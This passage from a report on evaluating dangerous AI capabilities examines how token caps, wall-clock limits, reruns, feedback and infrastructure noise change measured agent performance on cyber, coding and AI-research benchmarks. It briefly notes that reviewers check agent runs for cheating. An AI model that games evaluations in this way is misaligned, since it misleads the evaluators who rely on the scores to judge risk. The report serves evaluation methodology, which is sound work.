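The two biggest average gains varied a lot, with margins of about 11 points for FrontierMath and 10 for Humanity's Last Exam, nearly as large as the gains. The FrontierMath set also had only twelve problems, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

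AISI's summary of the same work reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software tasks, naming TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The table shows that McFadyen and colleagues found gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points on those benchmarks, respectively. Both results can be true because they cover different token ranges. On SWE-Bench Pro, AISI's comparison stops at 10 million tokens, while the table's starts at 16 million. On TerminalBench, the table covers only the end of AISI's range, from 7.3 million to 10 million.

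Agents benefit from more tokens on software tasks, but the largest published budgets already capture most of that benefit. Many published tests use smaller budgets. The low end of the typical range is about 930,000 tokens for TerminalBench and 473,000 for SWE-Bench Pro. The curve is only starting to steepen there, so an evaluator who stops at that point would miss most of the 25%.

### Why newer models gain more

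A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older models never solved, because it solves the same tasks more consistently, or because it solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured each of these separately:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, a rule meant to exclude lucky one-off successes.
- **Reliability** is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within the model's reach.
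- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens that a successful run needs on those tasks.

They then estimated how each measure changed with a model's release date, adjusting for task difficulty. They rescaled the dates to run from 0 for the oldest model on each benchmark to 1 for the newest, so each estimate is the change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty. The efficiency estimates are in powers of ten, and the table converts them to percentages.

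| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | −49% |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. That is a fair summary of the six benchmarks together, but in cyber, reach, reliability and token efficiency all improved a lot. The newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. An unchanged cap therefore becomes looser over time for tasks that models can already do, but it may still be far too tight for the hardest ones.

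A low token cap can hide gains in reach. On capture-the-flag, FrontierMath and TerminalBench tasks, these gains were concentrated on the harder tasks, which tend to need long runs. If a new model's main advantage is on tasks that take 20 million tokens, a test capped at 5 million will show little of it.

Small differences in reliability also lead to large differences in success rates on long tasks. Suppose an older agent has a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake in every million tokens, and a newer agent has a 2% chance. On a task that takes 2 million tokens, the older agent succeeds 0.9² = 81% of the time and the newer one 0.98² = 96%, a gap of 15 points. On a task that takes 20 million tokens, the older agent succeeds 0.9²⁰ = 12% of the time and the newer one 0.98²⁰ = 67%, a gap of 55 points. This is only a sketch, since real agents can recover from many mistakes, but it fits AISI's account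 of why older models gained so little from large budgets. Because the gap changes with the number of tokens allowed, estimates of how fast AI is improving, such as the growth of time horizons, also depend on the token cap.

The pattern does not hold for every benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues checked whether newer models' success rates climbed more steeply with additional tokens once the models had started solving tasks. The rank correlation between release date and steepness was 0.94 for the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.60 for both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 for SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

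### Long software projects and AI research

The largest token budgets so far are in software evaluations. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, built the *MirrorCode* benchmark with METR. An agent must recreate an entire program without seeing its source code, and its version must match the original's output exactly, including on tests the agent never sees. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The original paper used a budget of 1 billion tokens for most programs and set no time limit.

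The best-known result is for gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to recreate it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251. It technically failed, because even the best versions missed one of 2,001 tests, but for practical purposes it succeeded. Many software benchmarks cap spending at around $1 to $10 per task, and a $10 cap would have stopped this run after 4% of its spending.

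*MirrorCode* wasn't designed to compare caps, so it doesn't show how much of the result is due to the budget. The model also matters a great deal. *MirrorCode*'s developers estimated that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs such as a calendar utility, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 scored 56% and, like every other model at the time, failed on the most complex programs. One of those runs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The original programs are open source, so models have probably seen some of the code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and doesn't think it explains most of the results, but can't rule out that it helped.

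Whether AI can automate AI research is a risk question of its own, and here researchers have varied the budget directly. FrontierML, published by the company Induction Labs in October 2026, has 21 long tasks. Each agent gets 12 hours and a wallet of $10, $50 or $200 for computing power and data. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) gives the scores for two models:

| Model | $10 | $50 | $200 |
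|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 52.4 | 58.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | – | 29.6 |

Opus 5.5 gained about 3.0 points per doubling of its budget between $10 and $50 and about 3.2 between $50 and $200. Its score therefore rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the budget, much like success on AISI's cyber tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the weaker model, gained about 1 point per doubling. The budget covered experiments as well as thinking, so these figures measure the value of a research budget more than the value of tokens.

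Other evidence suggests that the returns shrink over a long enough run. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), Liu, Mang and colleagues gave four agents 100 million tokens each on 14 open-ended problems, including machine learning research and writing fast code for AI chips. They rated each agent's best solution so far with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The best of ten separate attempts will beat an eleventh with those same odds, because each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best. An agent that simply keeps starting over and saves its best attempt therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens.

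Several agents beat this yardstick early in their runs, so building on their earlier work helped. All of them kept improving up to 100 million tokens. But when the researchers pooled the problems, every agent was gaining fewer than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens by the largest budgets, so a fresh start would have helped more than continuing. On a programming contest problem, by contrast, the top ten human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents. On *RE-Bench*, an older benchmark of research engineering, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans again gained more from additional time.

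Higher spending has so far done little to help agents with the hardest kind of research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. These results are early and cover only one technique, but they are a reason for caution about extrapolating the FrontierML trend to larger budgets.

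### Checking the work

The largest gains come on benchmarks where the agent can check its own attempts. A hacking agent can try an exploit and see whether it gets in, and a programming agent can run its code. With more tokens, the agent can make more attempts, and it can tell which ones are good. Without such a check, it may be unable to tell that its first answer was wrong, or it may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

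*Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared ways of spending the same number of tokens on 15 hard coding tasks, using the older model Claude Sonnet 4. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, writing several independent solutions and keeping the best one solved 80% of the tasks, while a loop in which the model revised its code in response to feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the loop led by 93% to 78%. With 20,000, it reached about 98% or more, while independent attempts and pure reasoning both leveled off well below that. The loop did better only above a minimum budget, so a very low cap would have made the wrong method look best.

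McFadyen and colleagues compared the gains from larger token budgets with and without feedback on whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools and no way to test an answer, going from the typical budget to the cap added 8.3 points without feedback and 15.5 points with it. On FrontierMath, the gains were nearly equal, at 11.4 points without feedback and 11.9 with it. Feedback probably made little difference there because the agents could already check much of their mathematics by running code.

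HealthBench is the opposite case. Revising an answer raised scores by about 14 points, but the models got 90% of that gain within three submissions, which takes very few tokens. After that they repeated themselves, and the repetition guard ended at least 99.5% of the runs. Almost none came near the 10-million-token cap.

This makes it hard to say what larger budgets would do in biology, the other main subject of dangerous capability tests. McFadyen and colleagues included no biology tasks, and the closest benchmark, HealthBench, tests medical conversations without tools. Its flat curve is weak evidence about an agent that plans experiments or designs a genetic sequence. AISI suggests that gains may be smaller where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. Much laboratory work fits that description, because an experiment can take days and fail for reasons unrelated to the plan. Computational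 biology could be more like software, because an agent can run an analysis, check the output and try again.

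## Finding out whether a budget was large enough

When a run ends at its token cap, the model may be unable to do the task or may just have needed more tokens. The easiest evidence to get about which is true is the last part of the success curve, because the evaluator already has it.

### The slope at the cap

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much success grew over the last doubling of the budget:

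*g* = [*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

*y* is the success curve as a percentage. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. The researchers call growth weak if *g* is below 1 percentage point, which means that success rises by less than about 0.3 points between half the cap and the cap.

In the earlier example of ten runs capped at 10 million tokens, the success rate was 20% at 5 million tokens and 30% at the cap, assuming neither crashed run would have succeeded. A 10-point rise from doubling the budget is a slope of 10/0.301, or about 33 percentage points per tenfold increase, so the cap was too low to show where the curve levels off.

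On the seven benchmarks in the study, the test gave these results:

| Benchmark | Cap (tokens) | Models still rising at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 50 million | All ten |
| *The Last Ones* | 100 million | Three of five |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | All six |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | Most of the newer models, but not the two oldest |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | Two of six with and without feedback, two more in only one condition |
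| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | One of six without feedback, two with it |
| HealthBench | 10 million | None |

A few runs can decide whether a model counts as still rising. On the capture-the-flag tasks, each model has 355 runs, five on each of 71 tasks. One success between 25 million and 50 million tokens gives a slope of 0.94, just under the cut-off, and two give 1.9. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per model in each feedback condition, a single success that late gives a slope of 5.5. Chance may well explain the odd result on SWE-Bench Pro, where Opus 4.5 was still rising only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it. The AI Security Institute similarly warned that the plateaus in its study with Irregular could shift with larger samples.

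A flat curve is weak evidence that the budget was large enough if few runs were still active near the end. If ten runs get past half the cap and none of them succeeds afterward, the chance of a late success could still be as high as 31%.

The slope test can also fail completely on long tasks without partial credit. No model completed *The Last Ones* with fewer than 30 million tokens, so under a 20-million-token cap the completion rate would have had a slope of zero. The evaluator would have recorded a plateau just before the first completions. Counting completed steps would have been more informative.

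### Hitting the cap does not prove the cap mattered

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that another check, counting how many failed runs reached the cap, can mislead. Government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission took part in the exercise. The cyber part tested two unnamed models on Cybench and Intercode, two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks.

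The testers ran the models with caps of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens, then rescored the results under simulated caps from 10,000 to 5 million. At each simulated cap, a run counted as a success only if it had succeeded using no more tokens than the cap. This produces a curve of success rate against token cap without any new runs.

Model E reached its cap in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but doubling the cap from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate. The replay showed that Models E and F had both reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. Model F reached the 2.5-million cap in only 19% of its failed Cybench runs, mostly because it used a tool for giving up, yet its average success rate was slightly lower than Model E's (about 8% against 10.5%). The share of runs that hit the cap therefore depends partly on how readily a model quits.

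The transcripts partly explain why more tokens didn't help. Model E made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 29% of the runs examined, compared with 12% for Model F. The tests also had problems. An automated scan of the Intercode transcripts flagged failed internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks. If a task needs a download that the sandbox blocks, a larger budget may not help any model.

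The exercise raised the cap only to 5 million tokens, far below the budgets at which newer models gained most on AISI's tasks. It shows that these two models were stuck within that range, but it doesn't show that 5 million tokens is enough for cyber tests in general.

Replaying runs also assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under the smaller cap. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tested this on coding agents by separating the effect of enforcing a cap from the effect of telling the agent about it, which evaluators usually do together. The share of problems solved rose from 63% to 82% as the enforced caps grew. Telling the agent its budget added nothing beyond the effect of a placebo sentence with no information about the budget. This supports the assumption behind replays, at least in bug fixing. However, the placebo raised success by 7.2 points over saying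 nothing, so small changes in the prompt can affect results as much as a change in the cap.

To find out how agents would perform above the highest cap used, the evaluator has to give the capped runs more budget. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated all 21 runs that had exhausted their 5 million tokens, without the cap. Some agents improved substantially, but the cap explained only some of the poor results. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by contrast, submitted its work with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, because it had seen a shortened view of an input file and concluded that there were 49 items to process when there were millions.

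*AutoDataBench* (2026) is closer to AI research and tests whether agents can write useful training tasks for another model. Its developers suspected that scores might be low only because the 45-minute limit was too short. When they gave one agent 180 minutes, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The agent needed the extra time to try its tasks on the other model and adjust their difficulty, which it couldn't do by reasoning alone.

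Rerunning only the failures can make a larger budget look more useful than it is, because a second attempt can succeed by luck. If a model solves a task 30% of the time within the old cap, about 30% of its failed runs will succeed on a rerun even if the extra tokens are useless. The evaluator should therefore check whether the new successes came after the old cap, or resume the original runs from a saved state. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that summarize medical evidence, doubled a 40-message cap and reported how many reruns went past 40 messages. With the larger budget, one model caught up with another that had scored higher at 40 messages, so the paper does not treat the original ranking as a property of the models.

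### Plateaus made by the test

A curve can also flatten because another rule ends the runs before they reach the token cap. Without compaction, for example, a run may have to stop when the context window is full. The agent in the earlier example, which adds 1,000 tokens per turn, would fill a 200,000-token window after using about 20 million tokens. If the scaffold ends the run there, the curve will be flat between caps of 20 million and 100 million tokens.

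Turn caps also flatten the curve. On SWE-Bench Pro, 50 turns correspond to about 473,000 tokens, so an evaluator who kept a 50-turn cap and raised the token budget from 1 million to 10 million would see almost no gain. Allowing only one submission has the same effect, because a wrong answer ends the run however many tokens remain.

It therefore helps to look at the slope together with the share of unsuccessful runs that reached the token cap. The TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro figures below are for runs with feedback.

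| Case | Unsuccessful runs that hit the cap | Curve near the cap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 39% | Rising | The cap was too low |
| Model E on Cybench | 81% | Flat | The agent was stuck |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1% | Nearly flat | Another rule ended the runs |

On SWE-Bench Pro, that other rule was the repetition guard, which checked only for consecutive submissions with no tool use in between. The agents it stopped were resubmitting much the same answer without running any code, and they did seem to have run out of ideas.

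Missing information can also prevent a larger budget from raising an agent's score, or even cause it to lower the score. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a task in which agents estimate redshift, a measure of how far light from a galaxy has been stretched. Scores below zero mean that the agent did worse than always guessing the average. Without guidance, a longer budget lowered the average score from −0.43 to −0.71, probably because agents went further with a wrong approach. When agents had a description of the interface, the longer budget raised the average score from −0.61 to −0.38. A cyber evaluator who withholds information that a real attacker would have could similarly see scores plateau even though a larger budget would help the attacker.

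### More than one submission

McFadyen and colleagues compared each agent's first submission with the best result it reached after further submissions, with and without feedback on correctness.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain, without / with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 | 14 / 5 |
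| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | 12 / 13 |

Allowing only one submission lowers the score on all five benchmarks. Feedback had a statistically clear effect on eventual success on only two, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

Even the gains without feedback somewhat overstate what a real user would get, because the user would have to identify the correct submission. In a small pilot, another AI model could do much of this work on some benchmarks.

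Such feedback is less realistic outside cyber tasks. A programmer can run tests, but feedback from a benchmark's hidden tests may give an agent information the programmer wouldn't have. Nobody tells a researcher with a new question whether the latest answer is correct, so the 25-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam probably overstates the gain a user would get. Feedback also makes it easier to guess, so McFadyen and colleagues removed that benchmark's multiple-choice questions, on which an agent could have tried each option in turn.

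### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can spend them on one long run (serial spending) or on ten runs of 1 million each (parallel spending). For parallel runs, the usual measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same total budget, equal to each benchmark's cap.

| Benchmark | One long run | At least one of ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
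|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |

Splitting the budget into ten short runs helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. But it is also hardest to tell which of the ten answers is right on those two benchmarks, so a user may not be able to benefit. On the other three benchmarks, the short runs pulled ahead only near the cap. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath than they did with one long run.

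The comparison left out cyber tasks, but AISI's results on *The Last Ones* show how badly splitting a token budget across shorter runs can fail. GPT-5.5 completed the task in 3 of 10 runs, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. Ten runs of 10 million tokens would use no more tokens in total than one run at that limit, but they would almost certainly produce no completions.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues propose in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that, for a given model and task, the number of tokens needed for success varies fairly little from run to run on a logarithmic scale. As the token budget grows, the success rate on one task therefore stays near zero and then climbs steeply, and only the average over many tasks looks smooth. Ten runs that stop before the climb will probably all fail, even if the model would succeed with a larger budget.

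Once each run is long enough, repeating it can greatly raise the chance of at least one success. If GPT-5.5's true success rate on *The Last Ones* is 30%, the chance that at least one of ten full-length runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. An attacker may need only one success, so a dangerous capability evaluation should report both the success rate per run and the number of runs.

### Saving money on repeats

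Large budgets are expensive, so evaluators want to avoid runs that add little information. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduces optstop, an AISI tool that determines during an evaluation whether more repeats are worthwhile. It plugs into Inspect, whose *Early Stopping* feature can skip tasks or repeats based on the results so far.

After each batch of results, optstop estimates the success rate and a 97% credible interval, the range that contains the true rate with 97% probability under the tool's statistical model. It stops when the interval is narrow enough, by default 5 percentage points wide, or when new results barely narrow it further. It applies these rules to repeats of one task and to groups of tasks. If neither rule is met, the evaluation runs to its planned end.

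Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten repeats. All the planned trials ran, while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the score by an average of only 0.6 points on a 100-point scale.

These savings may not carry over to agent tests. The nine settings used public benchmarks of questions and writing tasks, with no long agent runs. In the setting with a success rate near 50%, optstop needed 815 trials before it stopped, more than twice the 355 capture-the-flag runs that McFadyen and colleagues had for each model. A smaller suite has fewer runs to skip, although skipping even a few runs of 100 million tokens would save a significant amount of money. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues make a similar case in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* for replacing fixed sample sizes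 with tests that stop once they have enough data.

Stopping early is riskiest when success is rare, because a single success may be the most important result for the evaluator. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the actual interval must be narrower than 1 percentage point instead of 5. The rule for stopping when results no longer change also becomes five times stricter.

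None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, since the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with a success rate of about 0.7%. Optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7% without the safeguard, but continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8% with it. For this test, Pilditch set the safeguard to switch on below 10% instead of the default 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it at the default, so evaluators of dangerous capabilities should probably use the 10% setting.

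Evaluators should group tasks by difficulty. An average success rate of 1% could mean that a model solves one very hard task in a hundred every time and fails the rest. A tool that uses the average to determine when to stop might stop before reaching that task.

Even so, skipping repeats is much safer than shortening runs. If the order of tasks is random, skipping repeats mostly makes the estimate less precise, which widens the confidence interval. Shortening runs removes successes that would have come late, and the confidence interval does not account for that loss.

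Suppose an evaluator has 500 million tokens for GPT-5.5 on *The Last Ones*. Fifty runs of 10 million tokens would probably all fail, which would put the success rate between 0% and 7%. That estimate is fairly precise, but it only covers what the model can do with 10 million tokens. Five runs of 100 million would give a very rough estimate, but if the true success rate at that budget is 30%, there is an 83% chance that at least one run would complete the attack.

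### Forecasting from cheap runs

Predicting the result of a large budget from small ones would take even fewer tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. The full evaluation involved five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. If every run in both reached its cap, the full evaluation would use more than 1,300 times as many tokens.

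Cheap runs are therefore useful for a first ranking or deciding which model deserves an expensive test, but much less useful for ruling out a dangerous capability. Jorgensen and colleagues also found that new models become able to do new tasks that are hard to predict, and those tasks may be the ones that move a model across a risk threshold. They conclude that evaluators will have to keep making longer runs.

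Predicting the result of many attempts from a few has a similar limit. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses up to about 100 attempts per problem to predict success over as many as 1,000. Such a forecast depends on an assumption about the distribution of difficulty across problems. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that a fixed number of attempts per problem can't determine that distribution, even with unlimited problems.

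Suppose a model gets one attempt at each task and succeeds on 10% of them. Ten attempts per task would solve about 65% of the tasks if every attempt has a 10% chance of success, but still only 10% if the model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the others. One attempt per task can't distinguish these cases. A second attempt at each task would, but it wouldn't rule out more complicated mixtures of success rates.

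AISI is developing its own forecasting methods and still treats the reliability of forecasts from lower-budget runs as an open question. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach, the set of tasks it can solve repeatedly, has stopped growing with more compute. For dangerous capability tests, this is a better criterion than the slope of the overall success rate because it directly measures whether the model solves new tasks. An evaluator could double the cap several times, each time resuming only the runs that had reached it, to avoid repeating finished runs.

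The evaluator still has to use a budget larger than the minimum to find it, and could mistake a gap in difficulty between tasks for the end of growth. The evaluator also has to check the minimum again for each new model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off before the cap, while most of the newer ones were still improving, so a budget chosen for the older models would have been too small for most of the newer ones.

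## Wall-clock limits, crashes and short testing windows

Many agent tests have a wall-clock limit as well as a token cap, partly because a hung run could otherwise occupy a server indefinitely. A larger token budget doesn't help an agent that runs out of time first. How far an agent gets within a token cap depends mostly on the model and its scaffold, but with a time limit it also depends on how fast the provider's servers and the evaluator's machines are running that day.

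### Why the same model can pass one day and fail the next

The length of a run is the sum, over all its turns, of three kinds of time:

*W* = Σ (*q* + *o*/*v* + *d*)

Here *q* is the wait in the provider's queue, *o* is the number of tokens the model writes, *v* is the speed at which the provider generates them, and *d* is the time the tools take. The model determines the number of turns, the length of its replies and the commands it runs. The provider determines *q* and *v*, and the evaluator's hardware affects *d*.

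An agent might need 200 turns to solve a task and write 1,500 tokens on each. On a quiet day, the provider generates 50 tokens per second, so each reply takes 30 seconds, and the tools take another 20. The run finishes in about 2.8 hours. On a busy day, the provider generates only 30 tokens per second and each call waits 5 seconds in a queue. Each turn then takes 75 seconds, and the full run would take about 4.2 hours. Under the 3.3-hour limit from TerminalBench, the agent would pass on the quiet day but run out of time on the busy day after about 158 turns. A token cap would give the same result on both days because the agent writes the same number of tokens per turn.

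McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to convert that limit into 7.3 million tokens, so this figure also depends on how fast their agents ran. At half the overall speed, agents would have completed half as many turns in the same 3.3 hours. Because token use grows with the square of the number of turns until compaction starts, the total would have been only about 1.8 million tokens. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no running times for its agents because they vary so much with the provider and the agent setup.

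How a run fails can also depend on the scaffold. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) tested two models with three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For both models, failures with the scaffold OpenCode typically involved idle loops and the time limit, while failures with OpenHands more often involved verification or the turn limit. A label such as "ran out of time" may therefore describe the scaffold more than the model. With only 50 tasks, most of the differences in success rate could be due to chance.

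A time limit makes sense when time matters to the attacker, for example in a race to exploit a flaw before its owner fixes it. The evaluator then has to match the speed an attacker could buy. Otherwise, the limit should be loose enough that it rarely ends a run.

### Limits on calls, runs and whole evaluations

Evaluators set time limits at four levels, and the consequences of reaching them are very different.

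| What the limit covers | Example | What happens when time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| One tool call | 180 seconds (McFadyen and colleagues) | The agent gets an error message and continues |
| One model call | 90 minutes (McFadyen and colleagues) | The evaluators repeat the run |
| One run | 8 hours (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | The run ends, usually as a failure |
| The whole evaluation | A few days before a model's release | No further run can finish |

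A time limit on each tool call can rule out a method. If cracking a password takes ten minutes and the limit is shorter, the agent has to start the job in the background and check on it later, which a weaker agent may not think to do.

The 90-minute limit on model calls mostly catches faults. McFadyen and colleagues let models use up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, and a call that used all of them would reach 90 minutes only if the provider generated fewer than about three tokens per second. At that speed the service has almost certainly malfunctioned, so it was reasonable to repeat the run instead of recording a failure.

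Limits on whole runs are harder to set, because a limit that is long enough for most models can be too short for a slow or wordy one. The command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task 8 hours. Its developers first ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than they expected agents to need, then chose settings that did not affect the scores. The leading models rarely or never reach the time limit, but Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of time on some tasks. Its running times varied widely, and it used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

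*AGIBenchmark* avoids this by basing its limit on the slowest model, and it records whether each run reached the time limit or failed for another reason. This matters because three operators, not all using the same hardware, each ran five of the fifteen models. *AGIBenchmark* therefore compares running times only within one platform. It also ran each task only once under each condition, so it can't show whether a run that timed out would have finished on a second attempt.

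Even an 8-hour limit would have cut off at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 solves of Zero Energy. According to Constantin, its median solve took 15.4 hours and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes, so between one and six would have finished in time. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours.

A 24-hour limit would have been misleading in another way, by making the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look more reliable than GPT-6 Astra, although both succeeded in every run that finished. At least 6 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would have counted, compared with at most 5 of GPT-6 Astra's 11. The newer model is faster, which may matter to an attacker, but a success rate under a time limit mixes speed with the ability to do the task at all.

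### Rules for reruns and restarts

By METR's account of its own evaluations, much of the work is dealing with broken runs. After tuning the agent on practice tasks, its staff launch six runs on each test task, about 1,000 in all. In theory these runs take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks or tasks need fixing, and METR has to restart runs. Reviewers also look for cheating and check whether the model had enough tokens. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

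Restarts can bias the score if the evaluator looks for faults only in failed runs. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its runs, and 20% of all runs have a brief server slowdown that doesn't affect the outcome. If the evaluator repeats every failed run that had a slowdown but keeps the successes, the measured success rate rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.30, or 34.2%. To prevent this, the evaluator should decide in advance which faults require a rerun and apply the rule to successes as well. Even then, repeating runs until they finish favors short runs, as in the earlier example of random crashes.

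Repairing a broken task can invalidate old results. Under Terminal-Bench's rule, models have to run the task again if the developers change anything the agent encounters, such as the instructions, the tools or the time limit. If the developers change only the scoring program, they can rescore the old runs. If they change only the documentation, the old results remain valid.

Such repairs can change scores a lot. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they fixed the defects, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, although the ranking hardly changed. The stable ranking is reassuring for a leaderboard, but less so for a dangerous capability test, which checks whether one model has reached a fixed level. A model whose score is 12 points too low could be wrongly placed below that level even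 if its rank is right.

### How much the infrastructure moves scores

The best measurement of this comes from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allocations of computing resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points, or about five of the benchmark's 89 tasks, between the smallest and largest allocations (p < 0.01). That is more than the gap between many neighboring models on public leaderboards.

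Giving agents up to about three times the resources specified for a task mainly prevented spurious failures. Without any headroom, for instance, a brief spike in memory use can kill a run that was going well. Beyond three times, the extra resources also let agents solve tasks they could not solve before, presumably because they could now use methods that needed a bigger machine.

This second effect is a problem when comparing coding models because it changes what the benchmark measures. In a dangerous capability test, however, it is a reason to provide ample computing resources. An attacker can rent a larger machine, so an evaluator who uses a small sandbox may miss attacks that the attacker could easily carry out.

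Scores also vary by chance, so a change after a server upgrade may not be caused by the upgrade. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of real software bugs, with three models and two scaffolds. The score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The variation persisted at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely next token.

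Results on hard tasks are especially unstable. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, describes a study at Shandong University in which repeating an unchanged setup changed the outcome on a median of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks. Switching scaffolds changed about as many. An evaluator who runs each task once before and once after a change to the servers could therefore easily mistake luck for an effect of the change, or miss a real effect.

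These measurements all come from software tasks. Cyber tests may be more sensitive because the evaluator has to keep a simulated network running as well as the agent's machine, but none of these studies measured that.

### The calendar as a cap

Outside testers can evaluate a model before its release only if the developer gives them access, and the release date limits how long they have. According to Constantin, AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from November 10 to November 13, 2026, which is at most 96 hours if both dates are counted in full.

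The table shows how many runs of median length fit one after another into windows of different lengths.

| Window | GPT-6.2 Astra (15.4 hours per run) | GPT-6 Astra (42.6 hours per run) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 3 | 1 |
| 3 days | 4 | 1 |
| 4 days | 6 | 2 |
| 7 days | 10 | 3 |

AISI completed 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. Given the median and fastest times, these took at least 134 hours in total, so some must have overlapped if all of them took place in those four days. For GPT-6 Astra, 11 runs of median length would take more than 19 days if run one after another.

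Evaluators can fit enough runs into a short testing window by running agents in parallel, if the provider allows enough simultaneous calls and they can build enough copies of the network. This doesn't help when a single run takes longer than the window. An agent that needs 100 hours will fail in a four-day (96-hour) window however many copies the evaluator starts, and the failure won't be recorded as hitting a token cap.

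A short window also makes it harder to recover from crashes, especially in the longest runs, which are the most exposed to faults. If a GPT-6 Astra run crashes 60 hours into a 96-hour window, only 36 hours remain, and fewer than half of the model's solves took 36 hours or less. Unless the evaluator saved the run's state, a restart would probably not finish in time.

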